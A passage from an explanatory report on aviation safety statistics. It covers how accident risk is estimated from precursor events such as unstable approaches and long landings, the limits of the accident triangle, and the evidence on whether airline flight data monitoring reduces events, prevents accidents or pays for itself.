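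In February 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked the FAA to define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them. Radar data suit this well because the FAA collects them itself and does not depend on airlines to volunteer them. The NTSB also wants the FAA to notify everyone involved in a near-collision or a collision avoidance command while the relevant data still exist. It asked the Army to start monitoring flight data from its helicopters, and the inspector general to audit how the air traffic branch manages safety and shares data.

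The FAA had already begun to reorganise. In December 2025, its administrator announced that a single safety management system, an organised process for finding hazards and reducing risk, would cover the whole agency. In January 2026, the FAA told the NTSB that it had studied helicopter traffic around the airport, removed Routes 4 and 6 from its charts and adjusted other routes. The FAA had not given the NTSB that study when the final report came out, and its published review of helicopter routes nationwide left out Washington.

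The NTSB also called for an independent panel to review the air traffic branch's safety culture. Some staff had told investigators they feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one specialist would not speak to them until after retiring.

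## Estimating accident risk from event rates

An airline with more exceedances isn't necessarily more likely to crash. In one comparison of large US airlines, those with more incidents had no more passenger deaths than the others. But some events precede a particular type of accident far more often than they occur on ordinary flights. The clearest example is touching down too far along the runway, which often comes before running off the end.

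Accidents are now so rare that an airline can't judge its own risk by counting them. In 2025 the world's airlines had 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights, according to IATA figures in InTravel Report (2026). Eight were fatal, or about one in 4.8 million flights. At that rate, an airline with 100,000 flights a year would average one fatal accident about every 48 years. It might have thousands of exceedances a year, so it would be useful to estimate its accident risk from them.

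### From unstable approaches to overruns

The basic relation is:

accident rate = sum over all precursors of (precursor rate × chance of an accident given that precursor)

Analysts can estimate an airline's accident risk by multiplying the rate of each precursor event by the probability that it leads to an accident, then adding the results. An event that happens once a year can therefore account for most of the risk, even when a nearly harmless one happens on every tenth flight. The precursor categories must not overlap, or the sum will count some accidents twice. The sum also needs a separate term for accidents on flights with no precursor.

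Unstable approaches and landing overruns are a good example because most of the numbers needed are available. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews continue 95% to 97% of those to a landing. At the upper ends of these ranges, about 3.9% of landings follow an unstable approach.

Slides from the same project, Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, show that 63% of landing overruns followed an unstable approach. Curtis, in *Go Around Decision Making*, gives the number of overruns as 243. The overall rate comes from van Es (2005), in *Running out of runway*, a study for the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory, which found 0.5 overrun accidents per million landings between 1970 and 2004. For 100 million landings, these figures give:

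| | After an unstable approach | After a stable approach |
|---|---|---|
| Landings | 3.9 million | 96.1 million |
| Overruns | 31.5 | 18.5 |
| Chance of an overrun per landing | 1 in 124,000 | 1 in 5.2 million |

Almost all landings from unstable approaches therefore end without an overrun. A pilot who makes 200 flights a year would make about eight such landings a year and would expect one overrun in about 15,000 years. Pilots therefore come to believe from their own experience that continuing an unstable approach is safe.

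The relative risk is the chance of an overrun after an unstable approach divided by the chance after a stable one, which here is 42. The attributable fraction is the share of all overruns that would not have happened if unstable approaches had been no riskier than stable ones:

attributable fraction = share of overruns after unstable approaches × (1 − 1 ÷ relative risk) = 0.63 × (1 − 1 ÷ 42) = 0.61

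If unstable approaches cause all of the extra risk, getting rid of them would prevent 61% of overruns. If something else, such as a strong tailwind, causes both unstable approaches and overruns, the benefit would be smaller unless airlines also dealt with that cause.

The relative risk is less certain than the attributable fraction. Investigators closely examine any approach that ended in an overrun, so they may call an approach unstable more readily than the people who assess ordinary flights. If 10% of ordinary landings would be unstable by the investigators' standard, the relative risk falls from 42 to 15. The attributable fraction falls only to 59%, because it depends mainly on the share of overruns that followed an unstable approach.

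An airline can apply these numbers to its own exceedances only if it uses the same definition of an unstable approach. The invented evening approach was unstable under the airline's own rule but probably not under Data4Safety's. *Quantitative Assessments of Runway Excursion Precursors using Mode S data* (2019) describes the same difficulty in a model of runway excursions, which include running off the side as well as the end. The model used the frequency of each contributing factor in several airlines' flight data, but the frequency of "excessive or unstable speed" depended on the chosen limit. The flight data also gave no frequency for crews asking controllers for a late change. The researchers therefore examined whether Mode S data, which aircraft transmit to ground radar, could supply the frequencies instead.

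Unstable approaches matter less for veer-offs, in which the aircraft runs off the side of the runway. Of the 277 veer-offs that Curtis counts, 66% followed a stable approach. The same calculation gives a relative risk of about 13 and an attributable fraction of 31%. Wind was a factor in 40% of veer-offs and a contaminated runway in 39%. Across both types of landing excursion, just over half followed a stable approach, so an airline that tracks only unstable approaches misses much of the risk.

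Go-arounds also carry risks. Crews told Blajev and Curtis's project that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding an aircraft performance limit. On the figures above, crews would have to replace about 127,000 landings with go-arounds to prevent one overrun, and about 12,700 of those go-arounds would be potentially hazardous. Overruns seldom kill anyone, while losing control during a go-around can easily kill everyone on board. The extra go-arounds may still be worthwhile because they would also prevent some veer-offs, but Blajev and Curtis reasonably want crews to go around only when landing is the greater risk.

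One estimate is that going around could have prevented 54% of all accidents, which seems too confident. It was calculated by multiplying 65%, the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing, by 83%, the share of runway excursions in a 16-year study that a go-around would have avoided. But not every approach and landing accident is a runway excursion, and the people who judged which excursions were avoidable knew how each flight had ended.

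### Long, fast and high landings

Van Es looked at precursors closer to the overrun itself. The study covers 400 overrun accidents to commercial aircraft in 35 years and about 796 million landings. Accident reports showed how many of the 400 aircraft had landed long or fast, but van Es also needed to know how often aircraft landed long or fast and stopped safely. Those numbers came from a few airlines' flight data monitoring programmes. The last two columns below follow from van Es's counts:

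| Factor | Share of all landings | Overruns with the factor | Relative risk | Chance of an overrun per landing | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long landing | 2% | 211 | 55 | 1 in 75,000 | 52% |
| Excess approach speed | 1% | 111 | 38 | 1 in 72,000 | 27% |
| Too high on approach | 0.3% | 29 | 26 | 1 in 81,000 | 7% |
| Tailwind of 5 knots or more | 3% | 49 | 5 | 1 in 487,000 | 10% |
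| Wet or flooded runway, compared with dry | 9% | 191 | 10 | 1 in 386,000 | 43% |

Long landings, fast landings and high approaches each had about the same chance of ending in an overrun. Van Es concludes that long landings increase the risk most because they have the highest relative risk, but the relative risks differ because each event is compared with a different group of landings. The landings that were not too high include nearly all the long and fast ones, which raises that group's overrun rate and lowers the relative risk of a high approach.

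The attributable fractions add up to 139% because many overruns had several of these factors. Of the 211 aircraft that landed long, 79 had also approached too fast, and 27 of the 29 high approaches ended in a long landing. An airline that prevented high approaches would therefore also prevent some long landings, but could count that benefit only once.

The flight data came from a small group of airlines, but the accidents were worldwide, and the overrun rate was 18 times as high in Africa as in North America. If 6% of the world's landings were long instead of 2%, the relative risk of an overrun after a long landing would fall from 55 to about 17. That is still a strong association, and only a very large error would remove it.

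Van Es notes that the association between long landings and overruns doesn't prove that one causes the other. More than 80% of the overruns after a long landing followed an approach without the full guidance of a radio glidepath, and the airports that lacked one may have been more dangerous in other ways. But a long landing leaves less runway for stopping, so at least part of the association must be causal.

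The chance of an overrun after a given precursor can also change. The overall overrun rate fell from 0.70 per million landings in the early 1970s to 0.25 in 2000–2004. Over that period, better anti-skid systems and automatic brakes helped aircraft stop. A modern airliner that lands long probably has less than a 1 in 75,000 chance of overrunning, so an airline that used that older figure would overestimate its risk.

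Van Es later compared business aviation with commercial airlines and found that their runway excursion rates differed by almost a factor of two over three years, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The same causes appeared equally often in both groups' serious events. Van Es attributed the difference in rates to how often each group made unstable approaches, fast landings and landings with a strong tailwind. This is some evidence that groups in which these precursors occur more often also have excursions more often, although the two groups also fly different aircraft to different airports.

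### The accident triangle

Safety managers often assume that fewer minor events of any kind will mean fewer serious accidents. This idea comes from the accident triangle, which has a few serious accidents at the top and many minor events at the bottom. Herbert Heinrich, who studied industrial injuries, proposed a triangle with about 300 accidents without injury for every major one. In 1969 Frank Bird published a new version based on 1.75 million accidents at 297 companies, with 600 near misses for every serious accident. Bird's near misses came from confidential interviews, so their number depends on what people remembered and chose to mention.

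The ratios vary greatly between industries. Walker counts 49,000 occurrences and 179 serious incidents in British aviation between 2000 and 2009, or 274 to 1. Bird found 20 near misses for each accident on the next level up. The two use different categories, and an industry can raise the count at the bottom of its triangle just by encouraging people to report more.

Bird claimed only that many lesser events come before each major one, not that the ratios were universal. This is true of most accidents, but halving the lesser events won't necessarily halve the major ones, because minor events and fatal accidents often have different causes. In 2025, the most common types of accident were tail strikes, landing gear incidents, runway excursions and ground damage, yet 43 of the year's 51 accidents killed nobody.

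In an invented example, an airline has 900 exceedances for flying slightly too fast with the flaps out, each with a 1 in 100 million chance of leading to a crash. It also has 100 for flying dangerously low, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance. If the airline halves the flap exceedances, its total number of exceedances falls by 45%, but its crash risk from them falls by less than half a percent. A severity score would help only if its weights reflected these chances, and the panels that set such weights rarely have enough accidents to check them against.

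Trends can mislead in the same way. In Britain, occurrences rose by 20% in those ten years, while no passengers died on UK flights by larger aircraft. Walker suggests that the industry may have been partly lucky. The rise may also reflect more reporting or more flying. Walker acknowledges that in many cases nobody has formally tested the link between accidents and the leading indicators meant to warn of them.

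### Incident rates and passenger deaths

Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang tested this link for major US airlines, in Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). They first needed a good measure of the danger to passengers. A count of fatal accidents treats a crash that kills one passenger in 300 the same as a crash that kills everyone. They instead estimated the chance that a passenger who picked a flight at random would die on it:

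risk per flight = sum of the proportion of passengers killed on each flight ÷ number of flights

A crash that kills a fifth of the passengers adds 0.2 to the sum. For the older national airlines from 1987 to 1996, the sum was 6.63 over 44.7 million domestic flights, giving a risk of about 1 in 6.5 million.

They then calculated each airline's rate of non-fatal events per 100,000 departures from January 1990 to March 1996 and correlated it with the airline's risk to passengers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose together in an exact linear relation, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relation.

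| Non-fatal events counted | Correlation with the risk to passengers |
|---|---|
| Incidents | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents | −0.34 |

Airlines with more non-fatal events had slightly lower death risks. Barnett (1997) had already pointed out in *Up Where We Belong?* that removing the minor events made the measure worse. Counting only serious accidents should have improved it if the minor events were just noise obscuring a real signal.

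This is good evidence against ranking airlines by their incidents, but it doesn't show that incidents are unrelated to danger. There were too few major airlines for that. With ten airlines, for example, chance could easily produce a correlation anywhere between −0.6 and 0.6, and an observed correlation of −0.34 would be compatible with a true one as high as 0.37.

The measure of deaths was also very noisy. An airline that averages one fatal accident a decade has a 37% chance of having none in a given decade and a 26% chance of having more than one. USAir accounted for more than half of the 6.63, but Barnett and Wang calculate an 11% chance that the unluckiest airline would do that badly even if all the airlines were equally safe. In the previous decade, USAir's risk had been about a fifth of the other airlines'. If the airlines were equally safe, no incident rate could have predicted which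 would have more deaths.

A rising rate of reported events does not necessarily mean that flying is becoming more dangerous. Large US airlines reported twice as many incidents and accidents per flight in the mid-1980s as in the early 1970s, yet the risk to passengers fell by two-thirds. Flying became safer during those years for many reasons, and people may have become more willing to report.

Barnett and Wang still think safety staff should study incidents to prevent future ones, but they object to using the total number of incidents as a measure of an airline's current safety. They used incidents and accidents in official records, not exceedances from flight data, so a similar test of exceedances could turn out differently. Such a test would have to apply the same rules to every airline's data.

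### When a near miss changes the airline

A near miss is evidence of danger, but an airline can also learn from it how to avoid an accident. If airlines learn enough this way, those with many near misses could be no more dangerous than the rest, which might partly explain why Barnett and Wang found no positive correlation.

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, looked for this kind of learning in US airline data from 1990 to 2007. They used Poisson regression, which suits counts of rare events, and included fixed effects to compare each airline with its own record at other times. This keeps lasting differences between airlines from distorting the result.

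Airlines improved after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of danger. An unusually bad period tends to be followed by a better one by chance, which can look like learning, but this cannot easily explain why an airline would improve after another airline's accident.

Dillon and Tinsley, quoted by their employer, Georgetown University, describe near misses as "outcomes that could have been worse but for the intervention of good fortune". An unstable approach that ends in an ordinary landing fits this description and gives the crew little sense of danger. Airlines probably learn least from this kind of event unless somebody analyses the data.

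The study tested whether airlines learn from near misses. It did not test whether these events predict accidents, but it does show that the chance of an accident after a given precursor depends partly on how the airline responds. An estimate from one airline or decade may therefore not hold for another.

### Extrapolating from ordinary landings

Checking most of these estimates against accidents would take a huge number of flights. On the figures for unstable approaches, an airline with twice the average share of them would have 0.8 overruns per million landings instead of 0.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 108 million landings from each of two groups of airlines, which together is more than five years of flights worldwide. IATA's *Runway Safety* reports an average of only 18 runway excursion accidents a year worldwide.

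Extreme value theory is a way to estimate the chance of an event more extreme than any in the data. Hydrologists use it for floods larger than any on record. An airline could apply it to measurements such as the distance from the start of the runway to touchdown.

The analyst sets a high threshold, *u*, and studies only the landings beyond it. For many kinds of data, the amounts by which values pass a high enough threshold follow a family of curves called the generalised Pareto distribution. The chance that a landing goes beyond some greater distance *x* is then:

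chance = share of landings beyond *u* × (1 + ξ(*x* − *u*) ÷ σ)^(−1 ÷ ξ)

The scale, σ, describes how far beyond the threshold these landings typically go. The shape, ξ, describes how quickly the most extreme ones become rarer. If ξ is negative, landing distance has an upper limit. If it is positive, very long landings are more common than they would be under a bell curve. As ξ approaches zero, the part of the formula after the multiplication sign becomes an exponential curve.

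In an invented example, 100 of an airline's 10,000 landings touch down beyond 700 metres, and σ is 80 metres. The airline wants to know the chance of a touchdown beyond 1,500 metres, which it has never seen:

| Shape, ξ | Chance of touching down beyond 1,500 metres |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | None |
| 0 | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 0.1 | 1 in 102,000 |

With only 100 landings beyond the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so any of the three answers could easily fit the data. More flights would narrow the range, which is another reason for airlines to pool their data.

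The method assumes that the most extreme landings come from the same process as the moderately long ones, and that conditions stay the same. That may be wrong for overruns. In 15% of the accidents van Es studied, the crew used the brakes, reverse thrust or spoilers (wing panels that reduce lift after touchdown and press the wheels onto the runway) late or not at all. The distribution of touchdown points doesn't show whether the crew armed the spoilers. A better measurement would be the runway remaining minus the runway needed to stop, because it reaches zero when the aircraft overruns.

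An analyst can test the extrapolation by fitting the curve to one year's landings and predicting how many will exceed a more extreme limit the next year. This tests the curve only slightly beyond the data, so a curve that correctly predicts the number of touchdowns beyond 1,000 metres could still be badly wrong at 1,500.

### Simulating the overrun

An airline can calculate how much runway an aircraft would need in a rare combination of conditions, instead of extending a curve. Combinations matter because each condition adds to the distance needed. Under the Flight Safety Foundation's rules of thumb, each second of floating above the runway adds 250 feet, each 10 feet of extra height at the start of the runway adds 200 feet, and each 10 knots of extra speed adds 300 feet on a dry runway or 500 on a wet one.

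Suppose an aircraft crosses the start of a wet runway 20 feet too high and 15 knots too fast, then floats for 4 seconds longer than usual. Each error would be fairly ordinary on its own, but together they use about 655 metres (2,150 feet) more runway, three times the 215-metre margin in the New Delhi landing described earlier. The total is approximate because the aircraft loses some of its extra speed while floating.

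*An Application of D-vine Regression for the Identification of Risky Flights* (2022) describes a fuller method by Drees and colleagues. They use quick access recorder (QAR) data to estimate how each risk factor varies on ordinary flights. A physical model then calculates the distance the aircraft needs to slow to a controllable speed. They run the model with many simulated combinations of factors, so they can study landings that need more runway than any in the recordings.

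If one landing in 10 million overruns the runway, simple random sampling would take about a billion simulated landings to produce 100 overruns. Drees and colleagues use a faster method called subset simulation. The computer might take the tenth of its simulated landings that used the most runway, generate more landings at least as bad, and take the worst tenth of those. Seven such steps, totaling several thousand runs, reach an event with a chance of 1 in 10 million.

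The result depends on how the factors vary together. If 2% of landings are long and 1% are fast, and the two are independent, one landing in 5,000 is both. But if 30% of fast landings are also long, one landing in 333 is both, 15 times as many. D-vine regression, the alternative in the 2022 paper, is a statistical method designed to represent this kind of dependence. Researchers can fit it to data from routine flights, which is useful because, as the paper notes, confidentiality limits access to flight data from accidents.

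Braking is hard to model because it depends on how slippery the runway is. Van Es describes decades of research that failed to find an acceptable way to predict an aircraft's braking from friction measurements taken by ground vehicles. Crews also tend to brake less than they could when hard manual braking is needed.

An airline can check a physical model by comparing its stopping distances with those of recorded landings. It can also enter the conditions of a known overrun and see whether the simulated aircraft leaves the runway. Neither test confirms an estimated probability such as 1 in 10 million, because that also depends on how often the worst combinations of conditions occur. The model is more useful for comparing options, since many of its errors will affect the result for each option in the same way. For example, an airline could use it to compare whether a lower approach speed or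 a firmer touchdown would add more margin at a particular airport.

### Which event rates to use

The evidence that a precursor predicts accidents is strongest for long, fast and high landings, but it applies only to landing overruns. The association is large, it holds even with large errors in the data, and physics explains most of it. Unstable approaches also have a strong association with overruns and a weaker one with veer-offs. In each case, researchers started from past accidents and worked backwards. A stricter test would rank airlines by their precursor rates and then wait to see which of them had overruns. Given the numbers above, this would probably take many years.

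The total number of incidents has not been shown to help predict passenger deaths, and the accident triangle is not a good reason to expect it to. A total of all exceedances has the same flaw, because it mixes events with very different chances of leading to a crash. An airline should therefore track the rate of each precursor separately and link it to a particular type of accident.

Such evidence is hardest to get for the deadliest types of accident. Overruns are common enough for van Es to have found 400, but they seldom kill anyone. Flying a working aircraft into the ground usually kills everyone on board, and IATA (2025) recorded no such accidents in 2024. Airlines still have good reason to act on ground proximity warnings, because it is easy to see how the situations that trigger them could end in a crash, but they can't reliably estimate how much safer fewer warnings would make them.

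## Judging whether monitoring makes flying safer

Flight data monitoring has helped some airlines make particular events much rarer. Nobody has shown that it reduces accidents, because any one airline has too few accidents to measure a change. The claim that it pays for itself depends mostly on savings in fuel and engine maintenance. These claims need separate evidence, since an airline could halve its exceedances without preventing an accident, or save fuel without becoming safer.

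### Feedback to the pilots of a small fleet

Lowe and colleagues made the most careful attempt to measure the effect on events. They analyzed 5,194 flights made between July 2006 and November 2010 by Learjet 60 business jets at the FAA office whose pilots they surveyed. From about 53 types of event, they chose two common ones whose limits had not changed: descending too fast between 1,200 and 400 feet above the ground, and flying too fast below 10,000 feet. The office's quarterly releases to pilots listed events that had become more common, explained their dangers and suggested how to avoid them.

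Both events became steadily rarer. To separate the effect of the releases from this general decline, the researchers modelled the pattern in the monthly rates and tested whether the rate changed after each release:

| Event | Releases that mentioned it | Significant falls | Significant rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descending too fast | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Flying too fast below 10,000 feet | 9 | 2 | 0 |

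If the releases had done nothing, 20 tests would produce about one significant rise or fall by chance. There were seven significant falls and no significant rises, a much stronger result than chance alone would be expected to produce.

However, the office sent the releases after bad quarters, and better quarters tend to follow bad ones by chance, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose an event happens 10 times a month on average, and an airline writes to its pilots after any month with 15 or more. Those months will average about 16 events. The following months will average 10, so the letters will seem to cut events by 38% even if no pilot reads them.

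The researchers' estimates are weak evidence for their conclusion that the falls lasted. The researchers removed the general decline by analysing changes between months, and in that kind of model the estimate for each release comes mainly from the few months around it. The largest fall in both events followed the first release, on 1 September 2006, which had only two months of earlier data for comparison.

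The steady decline over four years is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, so it could have had other causes. The pilots worked from at least six bases, so the office could have largely avoided this problem by sending each release to half of the bases a few months early and comparing the two halves.

### A fall that came mostly from changed limits

The corporate FOQA programme (C-FOQA) pools flight data from business jet operators. AeroSafety World (2010) reported that the rate of unstable approaches in the programme fell from 12.8% of flights in 2006 to 4.5% in 2009.

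The following year, the company that processes the data ran all the old recordings through its current rules. Austin Digital's *2010 Annual C-FOQA Statistical Summary Report* (2011) explains that event definitions and limits may have changed since operators joined. AeroSafety World (2011) published the new rates:

| Year | Unstable approaches, as first reported | Recalculated with the same rules for every year |
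|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 12.8% | 4.3% |
| 2007 | 9.1% | 3.3% |
| 2008 | 7.0% | 4.4% |
| 2009 | 4.5% | 3.2% |
| 2010 | – | 3.8% |

The fall in the rate of unstable approaches between 2006 and 2009 shrank from 8.3 percentage points to 1.1, and half of that had reversed a year later. Chance could explain the rest, because the programme had only about 200 flights a quarter at first, so the 4.3% for 2006 represents perhaps 34 unstable approaches.

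The programme's membership had also grown, from two operators at the start to nine by the end of 2008, according to AeroSafety World (2009). Even with identical rules, the yearly rates would cover different groups of pilots.

A better comparison groups operators by how long they have belonged to the programme. In the recalculated data, 4.7% of approaches were unstable in an operator's first year, and 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.6% and 2.6% in the next four. But only operators that joined in 2006 could have reached a fifth year by 2010, so the 2.6% may come from only two operators. *Greater Leverage* (Rosenkrans, 2013) reports that Steve Charbonneau, who chaired the programme's steering committee, later saw a "shallow decline" by calendar year and a clear one by years of membership.

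The programme has since become much larger. *Introduction to FDM/FOQA* (Bowman, 2025), a presentation from the company that now runs the programme, reports that over the first five years, events linked to runway excursions fell by 37%, those linked to loss of control by 38%, and those linked to flying into terrain by 49%. The presentation does not show whether the calculation followed the same operators throughout. Only 400 of the 600 operators that have joined are still active, and if the less careful ones tend to leave, long-standing members will look better than newcomers even if none of them has improved.

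Monitoring probably reduces some events more than others. *C-FOQA Data Show Continued Improvement* (Darby, 2013) reports that operators generally have far fewer flap overspeeds after their first two years in the programme. The rate of unstable approaches showed no clear trend for five years, then fell in 2011 to its lowest level up to then. This difference makes sense because a pilot who learns about flap overspeeds can avoid them by waiting for the aircraft to slow down, whereas unstable approaches have many causes.

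### How British Airways crews answered warnings

The most convincing evidence of improvement comes from British Airways. In 1991, its crews were getting many false ground proximity warnings. Holtom reports that the airline analysed 300 warnings and found that only 13% were genuine. Crews had responded correctly to 40% of all the warnings, and had not responded at all to about eight (20%) of the genuine ones.

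The airline changed its policy, introduced simulator training on the warnings and helped the manufacturer improve the system. When it later analysed another 120 warnings, crews had responded correctly to all of them. If crews had still been mishandling 3% of warnings, the chance of 120 correct responses would be only about 1 in 40, so the improvement is real unless the airline had changed what it counted as correct.

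Since the airline did three things at once, nobody can tell how much each of them helped. The airline could see from monitoring how bad the problem was and whether the remedy had worked, though monitoring did not fix the problem by itself. Crew reports would have been a poor substitute, because a crew that ignores a genuine warning may well think it was false.

United Airlines had similar successes, according to Aviation Today's *Air Safety and the Coefficient of Fiction* (2000). Its rate of flap and slat exceedances fell from 3.4 to 0.3 per 100 flights. On its Airbus A320s, both pilots sometimes moved their control sticks at once. The aircraft's computer adds the two inputs together, so neither pilot gets the response they expect. The rate of these dual inputs fell from 1.44 to 0.4 per 100 flights in three months. Such large falls are unlikely to be due to chance, but United's head of safety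 chose the examples, and the article does not mention whether the limits stayed the same.

### Flying to the metric

An event rate can also fall because pilots learn to avoid triggering the event without reducing the danger. Holtom says pilots follow procedures more closely simply because they know the aircraft records every input. That is a real benefit if the procedures are good and the rules measure the right things.

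An airline that counted only hard landings would reward pilots for landing gently but too far down the runway, and could increase its risk of an overrun while its figures improved. A pilot can avoid a hard landing by levelling off above the runway and letting the aircraft settle, which uses up runway. Charbonneau said that business jet pilots already did this to please their passengers. In 2012 their average touchdown was about 1,700 feet past the start of the runway, although most of their aircraft were certified for an approach that leads to a touchdown near the 1,000-foot marker. British Airways had rules for both hard and long landings, so it could see whether a fall in one came with a rise in the other.

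A sharp limit also gives pilots a reason to stay just inside it. The corporate programme flags an approach if the crew makes its last flap change below 500 feet. A crew that moves the flaps at 510 feet instead of 490 avoids the flag but hardly changes the risk. Analysts could detect this in measurements from every flight, since the heights would cluster just above 500 feet. *Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA)* (Dillman, Wilt and colleagues, 2015) discusses scoring how well a crew flew an approach as an alternative to counting exceedances. Those 20 feet would barely change the score, though pilots could still neglect anything it left out.

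The most worrying case is the go-around. British Airways' list of events included any go-around from below 1,000 feet. The airline promised not to blame crews for going around, but pilots who did not believe such a promise might land from a bad approach to avoid creating an event. None of the evaluations above tested whether pilots changed how they flew to avoid creating events.

### The insurer's comparison

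The best-known evidence about accidents is a comparison that Holtom attributes to "Scandia Insurance", probably the Swedish insurer Skandia. Airlines that had monitored their flights for 7 to 14 years had a lower accident rate than US airlines, and those that had done so for more than 14 years had less than half the US rate.

Chris Hart, the FAA's head of system safety, used a chart in a talk that appears to show the same comparison. Aviation Today describes the chart without naming the insurer. It covered 1976 to 1996 in three seven-year periods and grouped airlines by their years of monitoring experience (less than 7, 7 to 14, and more than 14). In 1990–1996, the most experienced group's accident rate was a sixth of the world average and half the US rate.

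Neither account gives the number of airlines, flights or accidents, and the most experienced group must have been small. An airline with more than 14 years of monitoring in 1990 had to have started before 1976, when very few had programmes. Suppose the group made 6 million flights in those seven years and had two accidents, compared with the four expected at the US rate. At that rate, chance alone would produce two or fewer about 24% of the time.

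Hart warned against treating the difference as the effect of monitoring. The monitoring airlines may have had newer aircraft, flown more under radar control and made fewer approaches without vertical guidance. Airlines with a strong safety culture may also have been the first to invest in monitoring, in which case the result would be explained by safer airlines choosing to monitor.

Differences between aircraft could alone explain why the insurer's airlines had half the accident rate of US airlines. Airbus' *Hull Losses* gives the newest generation of jets a rate of 0.10 hull losses (aircraft destroyed or beyond economic repair) per million flights in 2025, less than a third of the previous generation's rate. The insurer's airlines flew older types, but a gap that size would more than account for the difference.

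The lower rate among airlines with longer experience seems to support monitoring, since it suggests that the benefit grows over time, but it could have other causes. The airlines with the longest experience were also the earliest volunteers, so they may already have been safer before they started monitoring, and neither account has figures to check this. An airline that crashed often might also have gone out of business before completing 14 years.

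Airline safety audits pose the same problem. In 2024, airlines on IATA's safety audit register had 0.92 accidents per million flights, compared with 1.70 for other airlines, according to IATA (2025). The audits may help, but an airline has to meet a standard to get on the register, so the two groups would differ even if the audits changed nothing.

Comparing an airline with its own past avoids some of these problems but adds others. Boeing figures published by the Flight Safety Foundation show that the accident rate for the world's commercial jets halved in the 18 years to about 2018. An airline that started monitoring at the beginning of that period could have halved its accident rate even if monitoring had no effect.

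Regression to the mean also affects before-and-after comparisons of accidents, especially if an airline starts monitoring after a crash. *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index*, an FAA study, ranks eight large US airlines by their passengers' risk of death in three overlapping decades. A different airline had the lowest risk each time, and each of these airlines was in the bottom half in the other two decades. One airline ranked last in 1974–1983 and third in both later decades. If it had begun monitoring in 1984, its managers could have reported a large improvement that monitoring may not have caused.

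### How many flights it would take

Suppose one airline wants to test whether monitoring has halved its accident rate. It compares equal numbers of flights before and after, wants an 80% chance of detecting the change, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. For rare events, the number of flights it needs in each period is approximately:

flights = 7.85 × (old rate + new rate) ÷ (old rate − new rate)²

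If the new rate is half the old one, this simplifies to 47 ÷ old rate. The world's airlines had 1.13 accidents per million flights in 2024, according to IATA. The table also uses the fatal accident rate for 2025 given earlier and the corporate programme's five-year average for unstable approaches:

| What is halved | Old rate per million flights | Flights needed in each period | Time in each period at 100,000 flights a year |
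|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents | 0.21 | 228 million | 2,280 years |
| All accidents | 1.13 | 42 million | 420 years |
| Unstable approaches | 38,000 | 1,200 | Less than a week |

An airline with a million flights a year would still need 42 years of flights before it began monitoring and 42 years after to test the effect of monitoring on all accidents. The 42 million flights in each period are slightly more than all the world's airlines made in 2024.

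Halving the accident rate is also optimistic. To detect a 10% reduction, researchers would need about 1.3 billion flights in each group, or more than 30 years of world traffic. The lack of proof that monitoring prevents accidents is therefore not evidence that it fails to, but any airline claiming such proof from its own record is almost certainly mistaken.

The practical alternative is to estimate the effect indirectly. If eliminating unstable approaches would prevent 61% of landing overruns, as estimated earlier, then monitoring that cut unstable approaches by 10% would prevent about 6% of overruns. This estimate is reasonable only if unstable approaches cause the overruns and crews did not merely learn to stay inside the monitored limits.

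### Whether monitoring pays for itself

The most detailed public estimate of costs and savings is in the 1997 report to Congress that the Flight Safety Foundation reprinted. An FAA contractor calculated these annual figures, except for the last row, which follows from them:

| | 15 aircraft | 50 aircraft | 100 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of equipment and staff | $483,500 | $759,000 | $1,267,000 |
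| Fuel saved | $145,800 | $486,000 | $972,000 |
| Engine maintenance saved | $300,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Accident costs saved | $49,500 | $165,000 | $330,000 |
| Net saving | $11,800 | $892,000 | $2,035,000 |
| Cut in accident costs needed to pay for the programme on safety alone | 9.8% | 4.6% | 3.8% |

Safety accounts for only a tenth of the savings. The contractor assumed that airlines would lose two aircraft per million departures at $150 million each, or $300 per departure, and that monitoring would cut this cost by a hypothetical 1%, or $3. The safety saving of $165,000 for 50 aircraft therefore implies 55,000 departures a year.

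The other savings came from cuts of 0.5% in fuel use and 1% in engine maintenance, which were assumed after discussions with one airline in the FAA's demonstration project. If the engine maintenance saving were only 0.1%, a 50-aircraft airline would lose about $8,000 a year. The congressional auditors could not verify the figures because the contractor had not finished its study. In August 1998, the FAA's project manager told the Flight Safety Foundation that the continuing work generally supported the estimates, meaning those for operating costs rather than savings.

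The estimate also helps explain why small airlines were slow to volunteer. A programme cost about $32,000 per aircraft a year if it covered 15 aircraft and about $13,000 if it covered 100, mainly because even a small programme needs staff.

Since then, flying has become much safer, so preventing the same share of crashes saves less money. If each loss still costs $150 million, the expected cost of losing an aircraft falls from $300 per departure to $15 at Airbus's 2025 accident rate for the newest jets. A 50-aircraft programme with its 1997 costs would have to prevent 92% of those losses to pay for itself on safety alone. Prices have changed since 1997, so this isn't an estimate for a modern airline, but the twentyfold fall in the accident rate affects the result more than most price changes would.

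Preventing less serious damage may now be a better financial reason to monitor than preventing crashes. Lau (2026), in *Better Pilot Training Saves Money*, writes that the cost of incidents such as tail strikes and hard landings has surged even though hull losses and deaths are at historic lows. Lau recommends monitoring alongside better training. These incidents are common enough for an airline to measure whether they become less frequent, and it knows what it paid for each repair.

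Sellers of monitoring software make more precise claims. GE Digital's sales leaflet *Safety Insight for Airlines* (2024) puts the cost of aircraft damage and passenger compensation from accidents and incidents at $915 million in 2018, and claims that training based on flight data could save $82 million a year. The $82 million is 9% of that cost, and the leaflet also claims that data reduce safety incidents by 9%. The estimated saving is therefore only as credible as the seller's claim about incidents.

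### What a staggered start could show

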